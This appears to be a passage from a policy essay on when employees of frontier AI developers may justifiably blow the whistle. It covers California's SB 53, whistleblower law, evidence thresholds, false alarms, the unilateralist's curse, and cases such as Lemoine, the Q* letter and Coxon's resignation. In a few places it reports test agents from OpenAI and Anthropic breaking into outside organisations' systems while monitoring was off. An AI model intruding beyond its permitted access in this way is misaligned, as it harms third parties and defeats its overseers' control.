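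California has turned some of these promises into legal duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies its strictest rules to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. An employee who sees such a company ignore its framework is now probably witnessing a violation of state law.

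A company can word a promise so vaguely that nobody could show it was broken, for instance by promising "appropriate" safeguards. It can also keep every promise and still be reckless, because it promised too little. Some breaches, such as publishing a routine report two weeks late, endanger nobody.

A company can also change a voluntary commitment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for matching safeguards to the dangers of its models, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

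A company might pledge to stop training any model that lacks adequate safeguards, then withdraw the pledge. An employee who sees managers continue such training can report a broken promise only if it happens before the withdrawal, although the danger to the public is the same afterwards. After the withdrawal, the employee can still argue that the training is reckless, and can cite the old pledge as evidence that managers once considered it too dangerous to continue.

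The managers may have had a good reason to change their minds. If rivals carry on, a pause by one company may achieve very little, and a company that openly withdraws a promise treats the public better than one that quietly ignores it. SB 53 allows companies to revise their frameworks if they publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, so for up to a month employees may be the only people who know that the old standard has gone.

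A 2025 draft of a report on AI policy for California's governor seemed to suggest legally protecting whistleblowers only if their company had broken its own policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, replied that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, since a company without a policy could never violate one. SB 53 avoids the most serious form of this problem by requiring large developers to have a framework, but it still gives them a reason to keep the framework modest.

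### Misleading public statements

A lie about safety is wrong whether or not the danger is real. An insider who reveals one only has to show that managers told the public something they knew was false, not that AI threatens humanity or even that the model is unsafe.

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new model. The managers who left the weapons finding out of their safety report therefore probably broke the law if they work for a large developer in California. Before SB 53 took effect in 2026, their conduct would have been much harder to call illegal.

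Companies can mislead without saying anything false. A report may truthfully state that testers found no dangerous ability, when they asked the model only once. The California Legislature exempted statements that companies made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, and it let companies redact details to protect trade secrets or security. Both exceptions seem sensible, but they make it harder for an insider to tell a lawful omission from a deception.

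A company can be completely honest about a risk and still be reckless. A chief executive who publicly says that the company's AI has a ten per cent chance of killing everyone, and continues to develop it, has deceived nobody. An insider then has little to disclose about the general risk, because it is already public, but may have more to disclose about which precautions the company has skipped.

### Common practice in the industry

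If every other developer keeps a human watching a powerful model during risky tests, a company that doesn't will struggle to explain why. Insiders who have worked at several developers are well placed to make this comparison. For many practices, though, no norm exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) concludes that the industry has not yet agreed on norms even for transparency.

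Even a practice common to a whole industry may be careless. Hand dealt with this in an earlier case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two coal barges had sunk in a gale off New Jersey, and the tugs towing them had no working radios to receive the storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held these tugs' owners responsible because a whole trade may be too slow to adopt an available safeguard.

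AI developers were in a similar position in 2026. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a briefing by two researchers at the think tank GovAI, who said that developers often run their most powerful models internally with key safeguards switched off. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said that its models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they broke into three organisations. So neither company could have convincingly defended itself by saying that the other had done the same.

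Testers can have a good reason to switch off a model's safeguards, because they need to see what it does without restrictions to learn how dangerous it could become in the wrong hands. That justifies removing the filters that make the model refuse harmful requests, but not leaving it unmonitored or connecting it to the open internet. An employee who reports only that "the safeguards were off" has therefore left out the most important detail, which is which safeguards were off.

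Departing from common practice is not always reckless, since a company may have found a better safeguard. A small team that can shut down a model within seconds might need fewer approvals than a large one.

### The absence of consent

The public's lack of consent is a powerful objection to how the AI industry operates, but it is too general to justify a particular disclosure because it applies equally to every release by every developer. An insider who relies on it alone has grounds for a public warning, but has not yet identified a confidential fact that the public needs.

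Consent is a more useful test when the company could have asked specific people and chose not to. If staff know that test agents can reach another organisation's computers, managers can warn that organisation, get its permission or block the connection. If they do none of these, they fail identifiable people, which is a much more definite wrong than failing to consult the world's eight billion people.

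Companies may reply that elected governments have consented on the public's behalf by leaving AI development largely unregulated. This argument has some force if legislators understood a risk and decided to tolerate it, but none if the company hid the risk from them.

### Wrongdoing or policy disagreement

Many employees of frontier developers think the industry is moving too fast. If that opinion were enough to make a release wrongful, nearly every release would justify a leak. One way to separate wrongdoing from policy disagreement is to ask whether the insider would still have grounds to complain if she changed her mind about the speed of AI development. She would no longer have grounds to say "We should not be building this," but she could still complain that the company told the government it ran a test when it didn't, because even somebody who wants faster progress can object to that.

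The test is inconclusive when people disagree about the size of a risk. Suppose managers study the weapons result carefully, conclude that the danger is small and release the model without telling the public anything false. The engineer thinks they have underestimated the danger by a factor of a hundred. If she is right, they have made a terrible mistake, but they may not have been reckless, because they were not aware of a substantial risk. Her case is stronger if they refused to let a biologist check their conclusion, or if they would have dismissed any result that delayed the launch.

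Delmas argues that government leaks may be justified when the state conceals either serious wrongdoing or "programs and policies that ought to be known and deliberated about". One of her examples is Chelsea Manning's leak of the count of civilian and military deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan. Counting the dead was not wrong, but the White House had denied having the figures. Federal judges disagreed about whether the domestic surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed was legal, and Delmas thinks this does not weaken his case if the public ought to have known about it either way.

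To defend disclosure on this approach, the engineer would have to show that the public ought to know a widely available model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and ought to be able to debate whether the company should sell the model. She would not have to prove that her managers were reckless.

The opposing worry is that employees would then overrule lawful decisions. Delmas considers this worry as it applies to government. Voters authorise a government to decide what to keep secret, and an official who leaks puts her own judgement in place of theirs. Delmas replies that past leaks have exposed gaps in public knowledge that were hardly controversial. She cites a report that most National Security Agency employees who knew of the surveillance programme opposed it. She also thinks deluded leakers pose almost no risk if they meet her other conditions, on lawful routes and limiting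 harm.

That last claim is too optimistic for AI, because a careful, sincere engineer can try every lawful route and still be wrong about what the public needs to know. But Delmas's point about the surveillance programme suggests a useful check. If colleagues who are less worried about AI than the insider also think the public should know a certain fact, she is probably not just pressing her own side of a policy dispute.

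The democratic arguments for and against leaking state secrets are both weaker when applied to companies. Nobody elected the managers of a frontier developer, so defying them does not defy the voters, as leaking state secrets might. But a company doesn't govern in the public's name either, so it doesn't owe the public an account of every decision. The democratic objection is strongest where officials have considered a rule and rejected it. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill, in 2024. An employee who leaked documents to pressure her employer into following the bill's rules would be trying to impose requirements that the political process had rejected.

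Officials who learn a new fact from a whistleblower can still decide to do nothing. The worry about overruling lawful decisions therefore seems weaker for disclosures that inform a decision than for leaks designed to make a project impossible. The difference is one of degree, since a damaging fact can end a project through public anger alone.

### What the law protects

Legislators have had to decide which of these subjects employees may safely report. The American laws below forbid retaliation, such as dismissal, against people who report to certain recipients, mainly public authorities and managers. The European Court of Human Rights instead considered freedom of expression in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023).

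| Law | What it covers | How serious the matter must be |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Violations of any federal, state or local law | No minimum harm |
| California's SB 53 | Violations of the Act, or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| Illinois whistleblower law | Activity by the employer that endangers employees, public health or safety | "Substantial and specific" danger |
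| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Violations of federal law, failures to respond appropriately to a danger, and security lapses that could let others take the technology | "Substantial and specific" danger, for the failures to respond |
| *Halet v. Luxembourg* | Unlawful acts, lawful but reprehensible acts, and matters of public debate | No fixed threshold, but the public interest weighs less at each step |

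Section 1102.5 gives whistleblowers broad protection, but only when a company has broken the law. Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies this as the most important gap in California's existing protection. SB 53 narrows the gap by protecting some reports of danger even when no law has been broken. It also makes certain conduct illegal for the first time, so section 1102.5 should protect reports of that conduct too.

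In SB 53, the California Legislature set a high threshold for danger, though a lower one than the 100 deaths or serious injuries that the Institute for Law & AI describes in an earlier draft. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The weapons-capable model fits the first description, but the law does not specify whether an added chance of 1 in 10,000 is "material".

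SB 53's list leaves out some grave dangers. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a model that offers extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. Conventional explosives are not on the list, no matter how many people might die. The Illinois standard would probably cover a report about that model, because it requires only a good-faith belief that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger. That standard applies to employees in every industry in Illinois, but most frontier developers have their headquarters in California.

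The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would give similar protection to employees throughout the country who reasonably believe that the company has failed "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want to delete the words about the response. They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that an employer could cite almost any cosmetic measure as a defence.

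The drafters had an ethical point, because a model's dangerous ability is not evidence of wrongdoing if the company is handling the danger well, and recklessness always depends partly on what the company did about a risk. But an employee may see the test result without seeing the response, which could be happening in another department. For a law that protects people from losing their jobs, Gitau and colleagues have the better argument. An insider deciding whether to accuse the company in public should still find out how it responded to the result.

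The bill would also not cover violations of state law, so a report that a company had ignored its SB 53 framework would not qualify on that ground alone. According to Bullock and Arnold, fears of highly speculative future harms would probably not qualify either. That would exclude many of insiders' worries about extinction, unless they can connect them to something specific, such as managers switching off a monitoring system.

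The bill had not become law by late November 2026. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as pending in early November. Senator Chuck Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections but that their AI policy is still unclear.

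State protection could change too. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a federal proposal that would override state laws on how developers build AI models. The office of one of the proposal's authors said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". If Congress replaced SB 53's duties with weaker ones, some conduct that is now illegal in California would become lawful again without becoming any safer.

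*Halet* ranks the subjects of disclosures instead of setting a single threshold. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg and gave a journalist tax documents belonging to multinational companies. The tax arrangements were lawful, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000 for the leak. In February 2023 the European Court's Grand Chamber found, by twelve votes to five, that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression.

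The Court held that the public interest is greatest in disclosures of unlawful acts, smaller in disclosures of acts that are lawful but reprehensible, and smallest in disclosures about matters that provoke public debate. It then weighs that interest against the harm the disclosure does, among other things. The ranking matters to insiders at Google DeepMind's London headquarters because the United Kingdom is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

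Hiding the weapons result would be unlawful wherever a law like SB 53 applies. Continuing to test agents in an environment with a known fault, when there is an easy fix, looks reprehensible even if no rule forbids it. A confidential plan to train a much larger model next year would at most be a matter of public debate, so an insider who leaked it would need to show that the public benefited substantially and that the leak did little damage.

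## Evidence, and the cost of false alarms

An engineer who believes her company has hidden a dangerous test result can be wrong about the danger, the hiding, or both. De George requires documentary evidence only when whistleblowing is a duty. But few people would think it acceptable for an employee to accuse colleagues in public on a hunch, so whistleblowing that is merely permitted needs a standard of evidence too.

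### Reasonable belief and convincing evidence

American whistleblower laws generally protect an employee who has a "reasonable belief", meaning that she sincerely holds the belief and that someone with the same training and the same facts could hold it too. In *Lachance v. White* (1999), a federal appeals court asked whether a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could reasonably conclude that an agency was guilty of gross mismanagement. De George's condition, as Lee quotes it, is stricter because the evidence has to convince an impartial observer.

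Suppose testers asked the model for help with a biological weapon 20 times and got something useful twice. One careful biologist might see a serious danger, while another might attribute the two results to lenient marking. An engineer who agrees with the first biologist has a reasonable belief but lacks evidence that would convince any impartial observer.

The two standards serve different purposes. A law against retaliation settles whether an employer may fire a whistleblower, and an employee shouldn't lose her job for an honest mistake in a report to a regulator who can investigate. De George's condition helps settle when silence is wrong. An insider who wants to know whether she *may* speak needs a standard between the two. Reasonable belief looks like the right minimum. If no competent colleague could draw her conclusion from the same facts, publishing it is careless, however sincere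 she is. Whether reasonable belief is also enough depends on what happens if she is wrong.

Babić's first condition for justified whistleblowing is competence. The whistleblower has to understand why the information matters, and guessing that something important is going on is not enough. A recruiter who overhears that "the tests came back bad" is guessing. The engineer who ran the tests isn't, though she may be guessing about the biology involved. Babić also points out that people can be right without being able to prove it. Many AI insiders will be in this position, because the proof is on company systems and they may have no right to copy it.

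### What an insider may have seen

An insider's evidence can be ranked by how much of it an outsider could check. A document that records a decision ranks highest. If a manager wrote "leave the weapons result out of the report", a journalist or an official can read the message and confirm that it is genuine. It is excellent evidence of what the manager knew and decided, but not of the danger itself. A later message may also have reversed the decision.

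A test result is better evidence of the danger itself. Outsiders can repeat the test if they have access to the model, but they usually don't before its release. The result may depend on how the testers worded their requests, who marked the answers and which version of the model they used. An insider who discloses a score without these details makes it easy for the company to dismiss it, perhaps rightly.

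A pattern seen across meetings is weaker evidence. An employee might notice that managers overruled the safety team before each of the last three launches, but no single document records this, and only the people in the room can confirm it. She is also more likely to remember the meetings that made her angry. Dated notes help, particularly if she also wrote down when managers listened to the team.

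Shared expert judgement comes last. A journalist can easily check a claim like "Most of the safety team thinks this is reckless" by asking the team, but an outsider learns much less from it about whether the team is right. The more independently the team members reached their view, the more weight it deserves. A reader commenting on the online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who treats agreement as stronger evidence when it comes from forecasters who don't usually agree. By that standard, objections to a release from a biologist, a security engineer and a product manager may count for more than objections from ten safety researchers who work closely together.

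This order reflects what an outsider can check, so it may not match what the insider has most reason to believe. She may learn more from a trusted colleague's judgement than from an ambiguous email. The strongest case combines different kinds of evidence, such as a test result and a message showing that managers had read the result.

### The disclosure threshold

How sure an insider must be depends on what is at stake if she is right and if she is wrong. Let *p* be the probability that her concern is real, *B* the benefit of disclosing a real concern, and *C* the cost of a false alarm, meaning a warning or disclosure about a danger that was absent or much smaller than claimed. Compared with silence, disclosure then has an expected value of

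*pB − (1 − p)C*

This is positive when

*p > C / (B + C)*

A whistleblower needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that her concern is correct if the benefit of a correct report equals the cost of a false alarm, but only more than 10 per cent sure if the benefit is nine times the cost.

The probability *p* is the chance that the engineer's allegation is true, which is easy to confuse with the chance of a catastrophe. In the earlier example, releasing the weapons-capable model added only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack, but she might still be 90 per cent sure that the test result is sound and that managers hid it. The small chance of an attack is already included in *B*, the 20 expected lives, out of 100, that her disclosure would save. Suppose a false alarm would do as much harm, through delay and damaged careers, as two deaths. That comparison is crude, but the formula only works with a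 common unit.

| Disclosure | *B* | *C* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden weapons result, one in five chance of stopping the release | 20 | 2 | 9% |
| The same result, if disclosure were certain to stop the release | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| The same result, with a public accusation that would ruin a named manager | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| A routine safety report published two weeks late | 0.1 | 2 | 95% |

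Someone who insists on being 95 per cent sure before any disclosure treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed danger. That makes sense for the late report but not for the weapons result. De George's demand for convincing evidence would therefore be far too strict as a test of whether an insider may disclose in catastrophic cases. It is easier to defend as a test of whether she must, because a duty to disclose may require her to sacrifice her career.

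The formula leaves out several things, including the harm a disclosure can do even when the concern is real, for example by revealing how to get the dangerous help out of the model. If that harm is *D* whether or not she is right, the threshold rises to (*C* + *D*) / (*B* + *C*). With *B* at 20, *C* at 2 and *D* at 3, she would need to be 23 per cent sure instead of nine. If *D* were greater than *B*, even certainty would not justify that disclosure, though she might be able to disclose less.

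She can also wait, an option the formula leaves out because it compares speaking now with never speaking. If the release is a month away, she might take a week to have a biologist check the result. Waiting is a mistake only if the delay matters more than what she would learn.

There is also a moral objection, because a false accusation wrongs the person accused, and a large benefit to others doesn't simply cancel that wrong. A large enough *B* would also push the threshold towards zero, which brings back the problem of tiny probabilities of vast harm. It therefore seems right to require at least reasonable belief, and to apply the formula only once that requirement is met. The engineer can also apply the threshold separately to each claim she makes. She may be sure enough to reveal the test result without being sure enough to say that a particular manager hid it on purpose.

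### Why striking evidence can still mislead

People who find alarming evidence tend to overestimate *p*, the probability that their concern is real, because they forget how common harmless explanations are. Suppose that two per cent of employees' serious concerns about their company are real, and that managers cancel a test without explanation in 90 per cent of the real cases and ten per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 concerns, 20 are real, and 18 of those come with a cancelled test. Of the 980 harmless ones, 98 do too. An employee who sees a test cancelled therefore has an 18 in 116 chance, or about 16 per cent, that her concern is real, even though such cancellations are nine times as common in real cases as in harmless ones.

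Sixteen per cent is above the nine per cent threshold for disclosing the weapons result, so a concern that is probably mistaken can be worth disclosing. But 16 per cent is well below the 33 per cent needed to accuse the manager by name. A second piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to 62 per cent, and a third to 94 per cent, but only if each is independent of the others. If two colleagues heard about the cancelled test from the same person, their accounts count as one piece of evidence.

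The two per cent figure is invented, and nobody has counted how many concerns inside AI companies turn out to be real. If the figure were 20 per cent, the same cancelled test would raise the probability that the concern is real to 69 per cent. An insider should at least base the starting probability on similar concerns. After agents from two developers broke into outside systems in 2026, a specific worry that a test environment is badly isolated deserves a higher starting probability than a general feeling that managers are doing something wrong.

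### Who pays for a false alarm

A false alarm harms the accused colleagues first. After six months, investigators may clear a researcher accused of hiding results, but people who search for her name will still find the accusation. The company may lose customers or delay a useful product, and a delay could help a less careful competitor.

False alarms also harm later whistleblowers. Managers who have dealt with one unfounded leak may restrict access to test results, so fewer employees can notice the next problem. Officials who have wasted months on a bad tip may take longer to read a good one.

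The last harm is to public attention. Forlini (2026), a reporter who covers AI, began an article about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with the words "Another day, another doomsday AI post". She wrote that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. People lose some patience with a warning that gives them nothing to do, even if it is correct, as Coxon's may have been.

The harm from a false alarm falls mostly on people other than the insider, who may therefore underestimate it. The same is true of the harm from silence, which falls mainly on the public.

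### The cry-wolf effect

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when a real wolf appears. If whistleblowing works like this, each false alarm makes every later warning less useful, and *C* is much larger than it looks. The best evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States, because about three in four are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter analysed tornadoes in the mainland United States from 1986 to 2004. After adjusting for other influences on casualties, such as tornado strength, they found that expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher in areas where the share of recent warnings that were false was one standard deviation higher. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Joseph Trainor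 and colleagues surveyed about 800 people and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, although a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict what its residents thought the rate was.

Other researchers found little or no effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), by JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, reports four surveys with 4,162 participants in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's false alarm rate nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. Simmons and Sutter's finding deserves more weight because they used recorded deaths and injuries, while the surveys relied on self-reports. But they could not observe why more people died.

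Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the effect experimentally in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. They made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low, and slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

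Together, these studies suggest that false alarms do some damage, but far less than the total loss of trust in the fable. The experiment also gives insiders a practical reason to state a probability. If a model turns out to be safe, an insider who said there was a one in six chance that it was dangerous has not raised a false alarm, as one who simply called it dangerous would have.

AI warnings differ from tornado warnings in ways that could make the effect of false alarms larger or smaller. A tornado warning can be checked within the hour, but a prediction of a possible catastrophe by 2030 can't be shown to be wrong before then, though impatient listeners may count it as false much sooner. Tornado warnings also come from a single official source, while AI insiders speak for themselves. Listeners could therefore distrust one insider without distrusting the next, though they may not bother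 to tell them apart.

### The unilateralist's curse

Many people at a company often know the same secret, and any one of them can reveal it. Suppose that disclosing it would be a mistake, and that each of ten insiders independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it to be right. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one discloses is 65 per cent. With 50 insiders, it is over 99 per cent.

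*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when any member of a group can act alone. If each of *N* people independently has a probability *q* of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>. This can happen even when everyone is unbiased and trying to serve the common good, because the person who most overestimates the benefits decides for the whole group.

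One example from Bostrom and colleagues is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how it works, and all of them kept quiet. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked it out. They thought nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons, so they published it, and in doing so one magazine made the decision for everybody. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether this was a mistake.

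The first of their three remedies is to share information and reasoning before anyone acts, since people often disagree because they have seen different facts. An engineer who finds the weapons result could ask the other testers why they aren't worried, and may learn that they fixed the problem last week. But talking isn't always possible, and people who have shared everything may still disagree.

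The second remedy is for each person to allow for the curse privately. An insider should ask how good disclosure would look if everyone else who knows the secret has decided against it, because that is when her own choice matters most. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires in a simple model where the true value of an act and people's errors about it each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. Someone deciding alone should act whenever the estimated value is above zero. With two people, each should act only if the estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

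The third approach is to defer to the group's decision while still disagreeing with it. The group might follow an existing law or custom, or take a vote. If a vote is impossible, each person can imagine one and act only if a majority would agree. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is unclear who should vote. Polling only the people who can reveal a secret leaves out everyone else the danger threatens.

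This last point matters a great deal in AI companies, where the people who know the secrets often own shares that might lose value if the secrets came out. The curse assumes everyone is aiming at the common good. If most of the ten insiders are also protecting their shares, an imagined vote among them is a poor guide to what the public would want. It would be better to imagine a vote among informed outsiders with nothing to gain.

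A rule of conformity would seemingly have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, since most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this obvious counterexample and reply that the rule might have allowed the leak if the imagined voters had included outsiders. They also suggest that successful mavericks may simply be more memorable than failed ones.

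*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects the rule more broadly. Loyalty, fear of punishment and the habit of deferring to others already discourage people from acting alone, so a further reason for caution may do more harm than good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the curse might have been a net benefit in the past for this reason. Employees at AI companies still face most of these pressures. The essay recommends that people who want someone to hold back point to a specific harm, which is good advice for managers who invoke the curse against a whistleblower.

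In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch the side effects. The same reasoning favours telling a regulator, who can investigate before acting, over publishing a dangerous technique that nobody can take back. Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three categories.

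He applies the warning to technology companies rather than whistleblowers. If five developers can each release a dangerous model, the one that most underestimates the danger will probably release it first. An insider who tells a regulator about that danger may be acting alone, but she also brings more people into a decision her company was about to make by itself.

### How silence spreads

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the mathematics of the curse is the same when any member of a group can *block* something good. Suppose an engineer's justified concern has to pass through ten people, including a manager and a lawyer, before it reaches the board, and each has an independent ten per cent chance of wrongly stopping it. The chance that it never reaches the board is about 65 per cent.

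Silence can spread among insiders even when none of them can veto disclosure. Suppose disclosure would be right, and each of ten insiders has a 70 per cent chance of wrongly keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep quiet is under three per cent. If they all follow the decision of the same senior researcher, it is 70 per cent. Each may then see that the other nine seem calm and conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

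An insider should therefore find out why her colleagues are silent before she treats their silence as evidence. If nine colleagues studied the test result and disagree with her, she has a strong reason to reconsider, but their silence gives her no reason to if they never saw the result or are waiting for someone else to speak. If she is the only person who knows, the unilateralist's curse doesn't apply, and the main danger is that she wrongly stays silent and nobody else can disclose the information.

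### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022, *The Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed the company's conversational AI system LaMDA was sentient. He had taken his concerns to Google's managers, who rejected them. Google put him on leave, and he published an edited transcript of conversations in which the system described its fears and claimed to be a person. Google said its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. It fired him in July.

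Lemoine had documents that anyone could read, but they proved little. Systems like LaMDA learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they can produce moving descriptions of feelings whether or not they have any. If a system is equally likely to produce such a transcript whether or not it is sentient, reading the transcript should not change our estimate of the probability that it is.

Blake Lemoine clearly fails De George's evidence condition. He probably fails the reasonable-belief standard too, because other people with the relevant training had similar conversations with LaMDA and did not reach his conclusion. He told the *Washington Post* that he had concluded as a priest, not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person. A defender could argue that the threshold should be low when the possible victim is a new kind of mind, but a low threshold does not help if the evidence does not make the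 claim more likely to be true.

### The letter about Q*

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, who returned as chief executive within days. Reuters then reported that several researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter and relied on unnamed sources. Some people at OpenAI connected the discovery with a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve school-level maths problems. The Verge soon quoted a source who said the board had never received such a letter.

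Q* was a real system. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a profile of Coxon, describes it as OpenAI's first reasoning model, able to break large problems into pieces. Coxon had early access to it in late 2023 and marvelled as it worked through a difficult crossword. OpenAI released models of this kind the following year, so anyone who told the board that Q* was an important advance was right. But its ability to solve school maths was weak evidence that it threatened humanity.

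If the researchers did write the letter, they needed very little evidence, because directors can ask questions in private and a false alarm would have taken a few hours of their time. But readers of the public report could examine neither the letter nor the model, so they had no way to tell a serious warning from office gossip. A concern that is reasonable to raise inside a company can therefore become almost useless as public evidence.

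### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in a series of posts on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly by racing to build AI that can improve itself. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish report that translates the posts at length, includes no internal document or test result. The only incident he mentioned was the Hugging Face break-in, which was already public. Hindustan Times reports that he rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets. In this report's terms, he gave a public warning.

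His posts combined claims that need different evidence. One was that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that executives and senior researchers choose sensible words for the press but "express fear privately". Outsiders could not check those private conversations, but they could ask the people involved. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed the general point the next day. According to Mint, two current Anthropic employees replied to him and agreed.

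The claim that the danger is real is much harder to support. Coxon could offer his own judgement and that of colleagues, who had largely seen the same systems and talked to one another. His work on pretraining, the first stage of building the models, put him in a good position to judge how fast they were improving, but it gave him no special knowledge of what a much more capable system would do.

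His charge of irresponsibility was even weaker as an accusation of specific misconduct. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would cut corners later under pressure. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he did not call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it inadequate to the pressure they were under. He also believed that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Readers can assess that policy argument without secret documents.

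Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares there would have vested, though he kept his OpenAI shares. Giving up money is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right.

Coxon's lack of documents counts against his having a duty to speak, but not against his being permitted to. The threshold for a warning like his is also low, because he exposed no secret and accused no individual employee. The possible benefit was large. Forlini put the number of views at over 150 million by 10 September, and within days the heads of rival companies agreed that development should slow down. Coxon can't take all the credit, because OpenAI had already paused some training, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned the day before Coxon resigned that AI was advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control it. According to KSL's *'Gambling with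 our lives'*, nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies had also signed a letter in July calling for regulation and a slower pace. These earlier warnings evidently hadn't stopped people from listening to his, which is some evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect.

The resignation also had drawbacks. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, praised Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Other critics saw the resignation as part of a plot to win regulations that favour the largest companies. Details also became garbled as the story spread. KSL, carrying a CNN report, gave Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk as under ten per cent instead of over ten.

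Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, gave the public better evidence on one point than Coxon did. He wrote that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to ensure that AI far more capable than humans acts as people intend. He helps lead that work and had little to gain from admitting that it was unfinished. He added that, according to Anthropic's published risk report, present systems have little chance of seizing power, so readers knew roughly how far his warning went.

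## When internal reporting has been tried enough

An engineer with good evidence that her company has hidden a dangerous test result still has to decide whom to tell first. De George says she should tell her superiors, and then everyone above them up to the board. Kumar and Santoro also treat disclosure as a last resort. They consider it unjustified where an organisation has an established procedure for employees' concerns, and they expect anyone who bypasses a procedure to explain why it could not have fixed the problem.

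### Why insiders should start inside the company

Others at the company may know something the engineer does not. Another team may have retrained the model last week, or a biologist may have found that its advice fails in the laboratory. The engineer's managers can check this in a day, while a journalist might never find out.

Managers can also act faster than anyone else. A head of research can postpone a release with a single message. An official who receives the same report has to work out what it means, check whether any law applies and ask the company for documents.

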